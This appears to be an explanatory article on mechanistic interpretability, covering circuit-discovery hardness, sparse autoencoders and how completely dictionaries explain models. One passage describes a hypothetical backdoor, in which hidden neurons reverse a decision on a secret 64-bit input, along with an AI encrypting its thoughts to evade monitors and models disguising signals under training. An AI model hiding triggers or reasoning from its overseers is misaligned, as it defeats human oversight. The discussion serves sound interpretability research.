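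The proof turns a known hard problem into a question about circuits. Suppose five people have six friendships among them, and you want to know whether any three are all friends. The corresponding network has 13 neurons: an input, an output, one for each person and one for each friendship. Its weights ensure that it contains a sufficient circuit of eight neurons exactly when three mutual friends exist. Those eight are the input, the output, the three people and their three friendships. The same translation works for groups of any size, and nobody knows a fast method for the general problem. A program that quickly found small circuits in any network would therefore also find groups of mutual friends quickly.

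NP-hardness might be harmless if the difficulty came from some quantity that is small in practice. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if the explosive part of the running time depends only on such a quantity. Suppose someone wants to find a circuit of ten neurons in a network of a million. A method that takes 2<sup>10</sup> × 1,000,000 steps would need about a billion, which an ordinary computer can manage in seconds, while one that takes 1,000,000<sup>10</sup> steps would need 10<sup>60</sup>.

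A follow-up, *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025), examined many quantities of this kind, including the network's depth, its largest weight, the number of inputs and the size of the circuit. If another widely believed conjecture is true, finding a sufficient circuit stays hard even when all of these are small.

Settling for a circuit slightly larger than the smallest doesn't remove the difficulty either. Given the usual conjectures, no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum, or within whatever percentage of it the user asks for. The same is true of fast methods that make random choices or are allowed a few errors. But the 2024 theorems don't rule out a fast method that always comes within some particular factor, such as twice the minimum.

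The 2025 paper extends the analysis to other questions that researchers ask about networks. Some of them are easy.

| Question | For known inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Does some circuit of at most u neurons reproduce the output? | Hard | Harder still |
| Does removing some set of at most u neurons change the output? | Hard | Hard |
| Can activations copied from another input, in at most u neurons, make the network produce that input's output? | Hard | Hard |
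| Does the output survive the loss of any k neurons from a given group? | Hard in general, feasible for a small group | Hard in general, feasible for a small group and few inputs |
| Which neurons respond to one set of examples but not to another? | Easy | Open |
| What is one circuit that reproduces the output, and one neuron it cannot do without? | Easy | Open |

The question about losing neurons from a given group shows how a small parameter can help, because the group can be small even when the network is huge. A group of 20 neurons has about a million subsets, and a computer can test the network with each subset removed.

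The question in the last row is easy because it can be answered by deleting neurons one at a time, in any order, until the output changes. This must happen at some step, since the whole network gives the right output and an empty one doesn't. The circuit just before that step still works, and it needs the neuron deleted at that step. Finding it takes at most as many tests as there are neurons, but the circuit may be full of neurons that contribute nothing. Adolfi and colleagues point out that a popular automated method, which removes components one by one whenever the effect on behaviour is small, is well suited to finding circuits of this weaker kind. They think this explains why the method sometimes gives interesting results and sometimes unreliable ones.

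There is also a large difference between explaining a network's output on known inputs and explaining it on all inputs. You can check a proposed circuit for one known input by running it once, so you can translate the search into a standard logic puzzle that existing programs often handle well in practice. If the circuit has to match the network on every input, even checking a proposed circuit is hard, and no efficient translation exists unless a standard conjecture is false. The 2025 paper uses this difference to partly explain interpretability illusions, in which a circuit matches the model on a test set but not elsewhere.

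*Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) proves a similar result for brains. Explaining cognition from its neural implementation stays computationally hard, even to approximate, after many practical obstacles are removed. In the worst case, neither a perfect connectome nor perfect recordings would then be enough. However, the proofs treat a brain as an abstract graph, and researchers don't always need the hardest kind of answer. Those who tested 106 types of neuron in the fly's feeding region learned a good deal by switching on one type at a time.

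These worst-case results show that no fast method works on every network, including networks whose weights encode hard puzzles. Recovering the algorithm of a trained network might be much easier. Finding the best weights for a network is also NP-hard in the worst case, but engineers successfully train very large networks because they don't need the best weights and the networks they train aren't the worst cases.

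Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have structure that makes circuits easier to find. For instance, if a network contained many sufficient circuits, a crude search might easily find one. They think the evidence so far suggests they don't have such structure, because existing methods often disagree with one another and find circuits that don't behave like the full model. This evidence seems too weak to settle the matter, since immature methods would fail in these ways even on an easy problem. The theorems do establish that any reliable method will have to exploit something particular about trained networks, and nobody has yet shown what that is.

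It is also unclear how much a full interpretation depends on finding the smallest circuit. An explanation that includes some unnecessary neurons could still be correct and readable, and even with a perfect list of the neurons involved, someone would have to work out what they compute.

### Several algorithms for one network

Even if a search did find a circuit that reproduces some behaviour, other circuits might reproduce it equally well but work differently.

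A very small network is enough to show this. Its task is to compute "exclusive or", so its output should be on when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is on. Between the inputs and the output are four neurons, each of which replaces negative results with zero. The output unit adds the first, third and fourth activations, subtracts twice the second, and switches on if the total is at least 0.5.

| A, B | First neuron: A + B | Second neuron: A + B − 1 | Third neuron: A − B | Fourth neuron: B − A | Total | Output |
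|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | off |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | on |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | on |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | off |

The first and second neurons can do the task without the other two. One detects that at least one input is on, and the other cancels that signal if both are on. The third and fourth neurons can also do the task by themselves, with one detecting A without B and the other detecting B without A. Of the 16 possible sets of these four neurons, six give the right output on all four inputs. These two pairs are the smallest of the six and use different algorithms, so a preference for short explanations doesn't favor either one.

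Even a single pair can be interpreted in more than one way. You could describe the first two neurons with logic, as "A or B, but not both", or with arithmetic, as counting the inputs that are on and subtracting two if both are on. Both descriptions are correct for every input in the table.

Researchers have also found this ambiguity in small networks trained on logic functions. When they listed every candidate explanation, they found several circuits for one behaviour, several interpretations of one circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network. This happened both when they located a circuit and then interpreted it, and when they started with an algorithm and looked for a place in the network that implemented it. Nobody can make such a list for a large network. Adolfi and colleagues proved that even counting a network's sufficient circuits is intractable in the worst case.

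One reply is that many descriptions of a system can be true at once. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) recommends explaining networks at several levels, from the task down to the hardware, much as Marr did. For example, other researchers have described what whole blocks of a network do to explain how language models retrieve facts, without mentioning single neurons. Explaining the neurons too would add detail without making the block-level explanation false.

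According to Vilas and colleagues, work at one level can also correct work at another. Neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits help process speech, but they understood what each part does much better once they had hypotheses about the steps of the computation. In language models, researchers found a location that carries factual information, but changing that location did not reliably edit the facts. Vilas and colleagues suggest that the researchers had misdescribed what that location does because they had not worked out the whole sequence of steps.

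This reply is convincing for descriptions at different levels, but "A or B, but not both" and "count the inputs" are rival accounts of the same neurons. An experiment can often distinguish such rivals. These two predict the same output for every ordinary input, but different outputs when we intervene on a neuron. Suppose both inputs of the small network are on and we overwrite the first neuron's activation with 3. If the activation only indicates that some input is on, the output should stay off. If it is a count, the total becomes 3 − 2 = 1 and the output should switch on, which it does.

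The choice between the two pairs of neurons also matters less for a full interpretation, because the network uses both pairs and a complete account would say that the output unit adds their results. The problem arises mainly when someone finds a part that would be sufficient alone and mistakes it for the whole explanation.

Some ambiguity would remain, because the same computation can have more than one correct decomposition. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, note that one can often rewrite a computation that spans several layers to use fewer layers or more. Someone who only wants to predict and control a network could accept any decomposition that gives correct predictions. It would be more worrying if two explanations that had passed every available test made different predictions about an untested situation.

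### How long the explanation has to be

An explanation might be unique and easy to find but still too long to use. Lillicrap and Kording relied on this possibility in their argument about Go and image recognition, and it can be stated precisely using information theory.

Two hypothetical networks each take a number from one to a million and answer yes or no. The first has learned the results of a million coin flips. The second answers yes whenever the number, written in binary, contains an odd number of ones. That rule can be stated in one sentence, using well under 1,000 bits. The coin flips almost certainly have no short description, because there are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible lists of answers and far fewer short descriptions. Fewer than one list in 1,000 can be shortened by more than ten bits. Yet both networks could have the same number of neurons, and their weights could look equally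 messy.

Real networks presumably fall between these extremes. Suppose a third network follows the rule for all but 1,000 of the million numbers. A complete description consists of the rule and a list of the exceptions, at about 20 bits each, for a total of roughly 21,000 bits. Without the list, the explanation is still right for 99.9% of the numbers, but it is wrong about every exception, and the exceptions could be what you most need to know.

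Gauderis and colleagues divide the length of a description in the same way:

L(network) = L(explanation) + L(network | explanation)

The first term on the right is the explanation's complexity. The second is the number of bits needed to correct the explanation so that it matches the network, which measures how unfaithful the explanation is. Scientists modeling noisy data have to trade these terms against each other because they don't know the truth. Researchers studying an artificial network know exactly what they are describing, so Gauderis and colleagues propose fixing an acceptable error first and then looking for the simplest explanation that meets it.

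They also require that what each part does can be reconstructed from its explanation, within the same tolerance. An explanation that gives the right final answers by a different method fails this test. They give the example of a network that identifies an animal and its colour. The two mechanisms look tangled in the original layout, but rearranging the network without changing its behaviour separates them, and each then has a simple explanation. Their approach depends on the conjecture that networks which generalise well have an algorithmic structure that people can understand. This is reasonable for the second network above but false for the first, and nobody knows how much of a large language model resembles each.

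Even a small incompressible part of a large model would be enormous. If, purely for illustration, only one bit for each of Kimi K2's trillion weights could not be compressed, a complete account would fill about 60 million pages of ordinary text.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* discusses the view that faithful explanations become more complex along with the systems they explain, until they are useless to people. It replies that neural networks ought to be easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, and that biologists are not discouraged. This is a fair point about access, but it doesn't answer the argument about length, because a network that stores a million random coin flips has all these properties and still has no short description.

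A better reply is that a long explanation can still be usable if, as Bushnaq assumed, most of it is stored facts that a person can look up when needed. A short description doesn't guarantee understanding either, since the code that trains a network is short but doesn't explain how the trained network works. Even when a short description exists, it may be infeasible to find, as when a million random-looking bits are generated from a short secret key.

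### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

We can test whether a compact explanation of a network captures something real by checking whether it shortens a proof about the network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of a few numbers, and wrote 102 computer-assisted strategies for proving a lower bound on a model's accuracy.

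The most obvious proof is to run the model on every input. With four numbers from 0 to 63 there are about 17 million inputs, which is manageable, but with ten numbers there are more than 10<sup>18</sup>. A proof can be much shorter if it uses the model's mechanism. Suppose an attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the number it weights most heavily. The proof can then compare the numbers in pairs, of which there are only 4,096, and bound how much the rest of the model could interfere. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs required more understanding of the model, and that more faithful understanding gave bounds closer to the model's true accuracy.

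The difficulty lies in the limit on interference. Trained weights contain many small deviations from the neat mechanism, with no pattern that anyone can describe briefly. A short proof can't cover each deviation separately, so it has to assume that they all push towards the wrong answer. Ten thousand deviations of 0.001 each could add up to 10, but if their signs are random, their sum will typically be about 0.1. As the assumed errors accumulate, the guaranteed accuracy falls, eventually so far that the guarantee is useless, even though the model may be working perfectly well.

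The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, is trying to use this difference by giving up certainty. Its researchers want to estimate a network's average behaviour from its weights, treating small effects as independent unless there is a known reason not to. They aim for estimates at least as accurate as those from running the network on random inputs for the same computing time. This approach avoids the most pessimistic assumptions, but the estimates will be wrong if the small effects are correlated in a way nobody has detected. Even small networks haven't been easy to interpret. In January 2026 the centre presented AlgZoo, a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that were still uninterpreted.

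### Structure in the parts nobody has examined

The risk of secret coordination resembles the objection, in the comment under *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, that structure elsewhere in a network could overturn any answer about the network. Suppose researchers have correctly explained how a model decides whether to carry out a request. Elsewhere in the model, a few neurons activate only when the input contains one particular 64-bit pattern, and then reverse the decision. The explanation would be right on every input the researchers were likely to try. Testing all possible patterns at a million per second would take more than 500,000 years.

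The objection holds if a "perfect" answer must be certain for every input. But you can sometimes show that a part doesn't matter without knowing what it does. If the unexamined neurons can change a score by at most 0.1, and the decision has a margin of 3, no pattern hidden in them can reverse the decision. You can calculate such a limit from the weights, and it covers untested inputs. The compact proofs depend on these limits, which are also their weakness, because almost every component in a transformer adds to the same residual stream, so later layers can amplify a small contribution.

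Anyone who settles for good heuristic arguments instead of perfect answers still has to account for self-repair and, the comment adds, for negative heads, which are attention heads that work against the answer the rest of the model favours. An explanation that left them out could be wrong about how strongly the model favours an answer, or about which answer it gives. The commenter also finds it unclear why researchers who have given up on complete answers should still call their project ambitious.

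Another possible fallback is to explain a network only for a limited range of inputs. In another comment on the essay, a mathematician asks whether small regions of data could each have a valid explanation, and together cover everything relevant, even if no single explanation holds everywhere. These local explanations could still satisfy someone who wants to predict a model's behaviour, if they can tell which region a new input belongs to. They would fail on the hidden 64-bit pattern unless someone had already found the region that contains it.

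Cryptographic results show that people can deliberately build some networks to hide structure even from someone who has all the weights. Ordinary training isn't designed to do this, so these results don't imply that existing models contain hidden structure. One participant in the discussion worries that a capable AI system might eventually encrypt its own thoughts, in which case methods that only look for suspicious signals would find nothing. Another argues that training a model against such signals encourages it to disguise them, and that a deeper understanding might be harder to evade. The possibility of evasion is a reason to want a full interpretation, but it doesn't make one easier to obtain. The more likely it is that a network has been shaped to mislead its examiners, the less they can rely on estimates that treat its unexplained parts as random.

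## How does sparse dictionary learning break a network's activity into parts?

Sparse dictionary learning relies on a guess about how trained networks differ from the worst cases in the complexity results. It assumes that a network's internal state at any moment, which consists of thousands of numbers, is roughly the sum of a few parts from a long list, and that each part has its own meaning.

Even a small model has too many possible states for anyone to examine one by one. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. Even if we record only whether each neuron is on or off, there are 2<sup>512</sup> combinations, or about 10<sup>154</sup>. If 4,096 parts made up all these states, and each part meant the same thing wherever it appeared, a person would need only 4,096 explanations to read any state, including states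 that nobody has seen before. Bricken and colleagues see no way to understand or search a space of this size without breaking it into such parts.

### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

The neurons themselves are the obvious candidates for the parts. Some have one clear meaning, but many are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in the 512-neuron model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so you can't tell from its activity alone which of these the model has detected.

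Researchers therefore look for features, the properties of the input or of the computation that a network represents, and usually assume that each feature is a direction in activation space. In a layer with two neurons, the two activations are the coordinates of an arrow on a sheet of paper. A feature is one direction on that sheet, and the arrow's extent in that direction measures how strongly the feature is present. Barez and colleagues also require that changing a feature's activation should change the behaviour associated with it. They warn that some concepts seem to correspond to more complicated shapes than one direction, so the assumption is an approximation.

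If features are directions, a network can store more of them than it has neurons, which is what the superposition hypothesis proposes. Suppose a layer with two dimensions has to store three features. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer reads a feature by multiplying each coordinate of the stored vector by the matching coordinate of the feature's direction, adding the products, and replacing a negative total with zero. The table shows the readings when each active feature has a strength of 1.

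| Active features | Stored vector | Reading of feature 1 | Reading of feature 2 | Reading of feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works perfectly when only one feature is active. Two active features interfere and halve each other's readings, and all three together cancel out, so the network can't distinguish this case from one with no active features. Both coordinates are polysemantic in the sense that each depends on more than one feature.

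Directions can overlap much less in larger layers. In 512 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.04, compared with 0.5 in the example. If ten other features are active at a strength of 1, they typically disturb a reading by about 0.14, which is tolerable. If 1,000 are active, the disturbance is about 1.4, larger than the signal. Superposition is therefore useful only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. This is plausible for language, since hardly any sentence is about Korean grammar, DNA and the Golden Gate Bridge at the same time.

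Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a network with a single neuron that can only be on or off. The network has to predict the next token in four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each with a different correct answer. If the neuron fires only in A, the network is certain in A but has to guess among three answers otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires in both A and B, the network always has to guess between two answers, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Because training minimises loss, it favours the polysemantic neuron even though no directions overlap. The team had hoped to make neurons interpretable by training models without superposition, but gave up after finding that neurons remained hard to interpret even when only one could be active at a time.

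Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, and some recent work finds single neurons easier to interpret than the hypothesis would suggest. Researchers can use dictionary learning even if the hypothesis is wrong, because the method only requires that each state is a sum of a few directions.

### The algorithm

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns these directions from examples. Researchers first run the model they want to study on a large amount of text and save its activations at one chosen place, such as the residual stream after a particular layer. Each saved vector is called x. The SAE's encoder converts x into a longer list of numbers, f, with one number for each dictionary entry:

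f = ReLU(W<sub>enc</sub>x + b)

Each row of the matrix W<sub>enc</sub> measures how far x points in one direction. The vector b shifts these measurements, usually downwards, so that weak signals don't count, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from f:

x̂ = W<sub>dec</sub>f + c

Each column of W<sub>dec</sub> is the direction that belongs to one entry. The decoder multiplies every column by the entry's activation, adds the results and adds a constant vector c. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average over the saved activations:

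‖x − x̂‖<sup>2</sup> + λ(f<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub> + f<sub>3</sub> + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty, which increases the loss for every active entry, and λ sets its weight. A direct count of the active entries would give the training algorithm no useful gradient, because the count doesn't change when an activation gets slightly smaller. Researchers also fix the length of each column at 1. Otherwise the SAE could halve all its activations and double the columns, which would lower the penalty without making the activations sparser.

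An SAE is not given the features in advance, so it isn't obvious that it will find them. Conjecture's 2022 interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, tested this on artificial data. The researchers made up twice as many features as dimensions, added them together a few at a time, and gave the SAE only the sums. To their surprise, it recovered the original directions almost perfectly across a nearly tenfold range of penalties. It also did well when the dictionary was up to eight times larger than necessary. With too small a penalty, however, it could reconstruct the data accurately from the wrong features, so a low error does not show that a dictionary is right. When Conjecture applied the method to a small language model, the results differed enough from those on artificial data that the team called for more experiments.

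### An example by hand

In this example, the three directions above indicate French text (feature 1), a date (feature 2) and computer code (feature 3). The trained SAE has these directions as both the rows of its encoder and the columns of its decoder, and b and c are zero. The model reads a date and produces the activation x = (−1, 1.73).

The encoder computes three numbers:

- French: 1 × (−1) + 0 × 1.73 = −1, which becomes 0
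- date: (−0.5) × (−1) + 0.87 × 1.73 = 2
- code: (−0.5) × (−1) + (−0.87) × 1.73 = −1, which becomes 0

So f = (0, 2, 0), and the decoder returns 2 × (−0.5, 0.87), which is the original activation apart from rounding. The SAE now describes the activation as the "date" feature at strength 2 instead of as two uninformative numbers.

The penalty is needed even in this small example. Because the three directions add up to zero, f = (1, 3, 1) gives exactly the same reconstruction, and so the same squared error, but it would imply that the text is also French and computer code. The penalty is 2λ for the first description and 5λ for this one.

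The penalty also introduces a bias called shrinkage. Suppose λ is 0.1 and a feature's correct activation is 2. An activation of 2 has no error and a penalty of 0.2, while an activation of 1.95 has an error of 0.0025 and a penalty of 0.195, for a total of 0.1975. Because training minimizes this total, the SAE's feature activations end up somewhat too low.

A French date causes a bigger problem. With French and date both at a strength of 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the encoder returns (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the reconstruction is only half as long as it should be. An exhaustive search over descriptions would find (1, 1, 0), which has no error, but in general this search is NP-hard, like the search for the smallest circuit. Bricken and colleagues had another reason to prefer the weaker SAE. It computes f in a single step, as a layer of the model would, whereas a more powerful search might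 find features that are mathematically present in the activations but that the model itself cannot access.

Finally, suppose that in all the saved text, French and dates appear only together and at equal strength. Their sum, (0.5, 0.87), also has length 1. A single "French date" entry with this direction would incur a penalty of λ per unit of strength, whereas the two correct entries would incur 2λ, so training would favor the merged entry. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that, without additional assumptions, no method trained only to reconstruct activations can reliably separate features that always occur together. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* presents a training algorithm that provably recovers every feature, but only for data that follow a particular statistical model. Nobody knows how closely a real language model's activations follow that statistical model.

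### Labelling the entries and testing the labels

The entries in a real dictionary don't come with names like "date", so researchers label each one by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly and looking for what those passages have in common. A dictionary can have too many entries for people to label by hand, so researchers often use a language model instead.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, had GPT-4 write a description of each entry. A language model then used the description to predict the entry's activations on other text, and the entry's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Scores varied widely among the first five entries in one of their dictionaries, which are in arbitrary order. They were 0.57 for "the number 5" (with some activity on names), 0.55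 for words beginning with "w", 0.33 for parts of personal names, 0.19 for legal terms, and −0.11 for "actions performed by a subject or object", a description that failed to predict the entry's activations.

A good score shows only that the label describes when an entry is active. To test whether the model uses the entry, researchers remove it. In the example above, they would subtract 2 × (−0.5, 0.87) from the activation, run the rest of the model, and check whether it stops treating the text as a date. Cunningham and colleagues did this with an entry that is active almost exclusively on apostrophes. Removing it mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token, as you'd expect if the model uses the entry to complete words like "let's". This is fairly strong evidence for the label, because the SAE learned the entry without any information about the model's output.

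### TopK and JumpReLU

Newer SAEs mostly avoid shrinkage by changing how they enforce sparsity. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest numbers in f and sets the others to zero. It doesn't need the size penalty that would shrink a 2 to 1.95, and researchers choose the number of active entries directly instead of searching for a good λ. According to Barez and colleagues, common values of k range from 32 to 150. A simple input gets as many active entries as a complicated one, so one variant sets the total for a whole batch of inputs and lets individual inputs use more or fewer. A JumpReLU SAE instead learns a separate threshold for each entry. If the threshold is 0.7, the SAE sets an activation of 0.6 to zero and leaves an activation of 2 unchanged. Because the output jumps at the threshold, the training algorithm must use an approximation there.

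### From visual cortex to language models

The method comes from neuroscience, where researchers had suggested by the 1960s that brains represent information with a few active cells at a time. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a sparse dictionary on small patches of nature photographs. The entries it learned were short bars and edges, each at a particular position and angle, much like those that simple cells in the visual cortex of mammals respond to. The procedure included no information about edges or brains, so the result suggested that these cells might respond as they do because edges are an efficient way to describe natural scenes. It didn't show that the brain runs the same algorithm, since they had fitted the dictionary to photographs, not to recordings from cells.

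Neuroscientists still use almost the same formula. *Relating sparse and predictive coding to divisive normalization* describes sparse coding as minimising a squared reconstruction error plus λ times a penalty on large responses. Sparse codes may also arise in other ways. Bricken (2025), in *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, found that adding noise while training a network to reconstruct small images was enough to make its activity sparse, and that edge detectors again appeared.

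The older algorithms search for the best f separately for every input, which is too slow for the billions of activations that a language model produces. SAEs made the method fast enough, and in 2023 two teams published influential demonstrations on models that were very small even for the time. Cunningham and colleagues used Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, open models with 70 million and 410 million weights. In their main comparison, the dictionary had twice as many entries as the residual stream had dimensions, which meant 1,024 entries for the smaller model. These entries scored much higher for interpretability than neurons, random directions or the output of two older statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and nearly vanished in the last, perhaps because the features there are more complex, or because their meaning lies in their effect on the output, which was not included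 in the automatic labeller's input.

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from their one-layer model, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries, and studied one with 4,096 in detail. It had entries for Arabic script, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing binary data as text. Holding the Arabic entry at a high value made the model produce Arabic, and no single neuron was equivalent to that entry. Across two separately trained models, dictionary entries matched much better than neurons did. This is some evidence that the entries are more than a convenient description of one model.

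In 2024, researchers showed that the method could work on the commercial models of the time. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million entries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest was roughly 250 times the size of the previous year's largest. One entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and when the team amplified it enough, the model wrote that it was the bridge. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a TopK SAE with 16 million entries on GPT-4. Their main finding was that reconstruction error fell smoothly and predictably as dictionaries grew. Each of these dictionaries described activity at only one place in its model.

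Since then, researchers have released collections of SAEs for open models, such as Gemma Scope for Google's Gemma 2 and Llama Scope for Meta's Llama 3.1, and anyone can browse the entries online. Much of the later work concerns what dictionaries leave unexplained and how much they change when retrained. The method has also spread beyond language. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) applies a TopK SAE to a robot-control model, using recordings of 500 attempts at tasks, to find entries associated with success or failure. The dictionary has only 2,048 entries, with 64 active at a time, but a small dictionary can be useful for this purpose even if it misses most of what the model represents.

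### Dictionaries for brain recordings

Biological neurons are often polysemantic too, which neuroscientists usually call mixed selectivity. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) treats mixed selectivity and superposition in AI models as a shared problem. Sparse dictionaries have recovered meaningful components from brain recordings, but on a much smaller scale than in language models.

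The clearest case is DUNL, a method that *Interpretable deep learning for deconvolutional analysis of neural signals* (Tolooshams, Matias and colleagues, 2025) introduces for the activity of single neurons. A brain recording unfolds over time, so each dictionary entry is a short response curve instead of a direction. DUNL describes a neuron's activity as a sum of these curves, and finds when each one occurred and how strong it was.

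The team applied DUNL to dopamine neurons, which respond both to how noticeable an event is (its salience) and to how good it is (its value). The two responses overlap, so researchers had often separated them by counting spikes in time windows chosen by hand. DUNL separated them into two components from individual trials, without averaging. The activations it inferred also carried more information about the size of the reward than the hand-chosen windows did. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, reports other uses, including detecting from activity in the thalamus when something touched an animal's whiskers, and finding distinct responses in the olfactory cortex to puffs of odour.

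Neuroscientists already knew that dopamine neurons signal both salience and value, so this result is evidence that the method works, but weaker evidence that it can discover unknown features. Ba, who helped develop DUNL, notes that a person still has to label the components, and asks whether those components are the true ones.

Researchers have also looked for sparse components in whole populations of neurons. *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills* examines whether the part of the brain that controls movement uses different groups of components at different moments and reuses them in new combinations. In one analysis, the components for slow increases and slow decreases reappeared alternately during a slow oscillation. During an oscillation of changing speed, the components for faster rhythms reappeared instead. This analysis depended on the researchers'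 guesses about which components to compare, so they also used a sparse method that doesn't require such guesses and shows how each component changes over time.

Some similar-sounding studies apply the dictionary to an artificial network rather than a brain. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) trains an SAE on a transformer that has learned to model activity in the mouse visual cortex, so the dictionary's entries describe the transformer. In *Disentangling Superpositions*, Zeng and Gallant (2025) break a language model's word representations into concepts and use these to predict brain responses. The predictions are as accurate as those from the original representations and much easier to interpret, but the concepts come from the language model. *A pipeline for interpretable neural latent discovery* does offer a tool for neural recordings, and validates it on synthetic data where the correct features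 are known.

None of these studies comes close to producing a dictionary for a whole brain. A language model can produce billions of complete activation vectors on demand, whereas a brain recording covers only some of the neurons for a limited time. Olshausen and Field's idea has therefore advanced furthest in language models.

### A vocabulary for states

A successful dictionary lets people describe a network's internal states in terms of features. They can identify which features are present at one place in the network, watch for a particular feature, and turn it up or down to see what changes. Bricken and colleagues add that people can measure how much a feature contributes to a layer's output, or design inputs to activate it. These uses depend on the dictionary's entries having consistent meanings and together accounting for a large part of what the layer does.

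The dictionary describes a network's states but not the computation that turns one state into the next. An SAE learns only from saved activations, without access to the weights that produced them or the layers that use them. If Jonas and Kording had labelled everything stored in their microprocessor's registers at every moment, they could have said that one register held a player's score and another the number 10, and that the score was higher a moment later. They would still have had to work out that the chip had added the two numbers, and why it did so then.

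Cunningham and colleagues found a dictionary entry in layer 5 that is active inside parentheses and makes the model more likely to predict a closing parenthesis. They had to run separate experiments to learn which entries in earlier layers activate it, because the dictionary contains no links between its entries. Newer tools called transcoders are meant to capture some of these links by predicting a block's output from its input.

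## How much of a network do learned dictionaries leave unexplained?

If a dictionary described a network's states completely, replacing every activation vector with the SAE's reconstruction would not change the network's behavior. No dictionary for a large model comes close to this, and the usual scores understate the shortfall.

### Measuring completeness

The simplest score is variance explained, which compares the SAE's squared error with the error of always guessing the average activation:

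variance explained = 1 − (SAE's mean squared error) / (mean squared error of the average)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than predicting the average activation scores 0. Because the score is an average, a rare feature barely affects it, even if the model depends on that feature. A dictionary can also score 1 without teaching us anything about the network. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that a dictionary of unlimited size could have a separate entry for every possible activation.

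Another common score, loss recovered, measures the effect on the model's predictions. A language model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers measure the loss of the untouched model, the loss with the SAE's reconstructions inserted, and the loss with the activations set to zero:

loss recovered = (L<sub>zero</sub> − L<sub>SAE</sub>) / (L<sub>zero</sub> − L<sub>original</sub>)

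Setting the residual stream to zero erases everything the model has computed about the text so far, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. If the loss is 2 for the untouched model, 12 with zeros and 2.2 with the SAE's reconstruction, the SAE has recovered 98% of the loss. But lowering a language model's loss from 2.2 to 2 through training can be very expensive, because loss falls slowly as developers spend more.

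Gao and colleagues recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss with their 16-million-entry dictionary, but they put this figure in a footnote because they think even very poor explanations can score highly. They prefer to measure the compute needed to train a model to the same loss from scratch. With the dictionary inserted, GPT-4's loss corresponded to 10% of its pretraining compute. The reconstruction therefore loses about as much predictive skill as the last 90% of the compute had added, but the 10% is not the share of GPT-4 that the dictionary explains. A full interpretation would also need dictionaries throughout the model instead of in one layer, and their errors could accumulate.

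*Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) still cites the 10% figure as its example of how much a dictionary degrades a model's performance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides newer measurements for a rough comparison, reporting the loss of nine open models with and without an SAE. Four of these are Pythia models, which were all trained on the same amount of text, so their training compute is roughly proportional to their size.

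| Model | Untouched loss | Loss with a standard SAE | Loss with the modified SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 4.54 | 4.72 | 4.71 |
| Pythia-160M | 3.95 | 4.11 | 4.10 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.19 | 3.30 | 3.29 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 3.20 | 3.18 |

With a standard SAE inserted, the largest model does slightly worse than the 1.4B model without one, which took about a fifth of the compute to train. That is better than the tenth reported for GPT-4, but this model is much weaker and was tested on only 256 passages. The 160M model loses less by this measure, since it still far outperforms the 70M model with its SAE inserted. None of these measurements covers a current frontier model.

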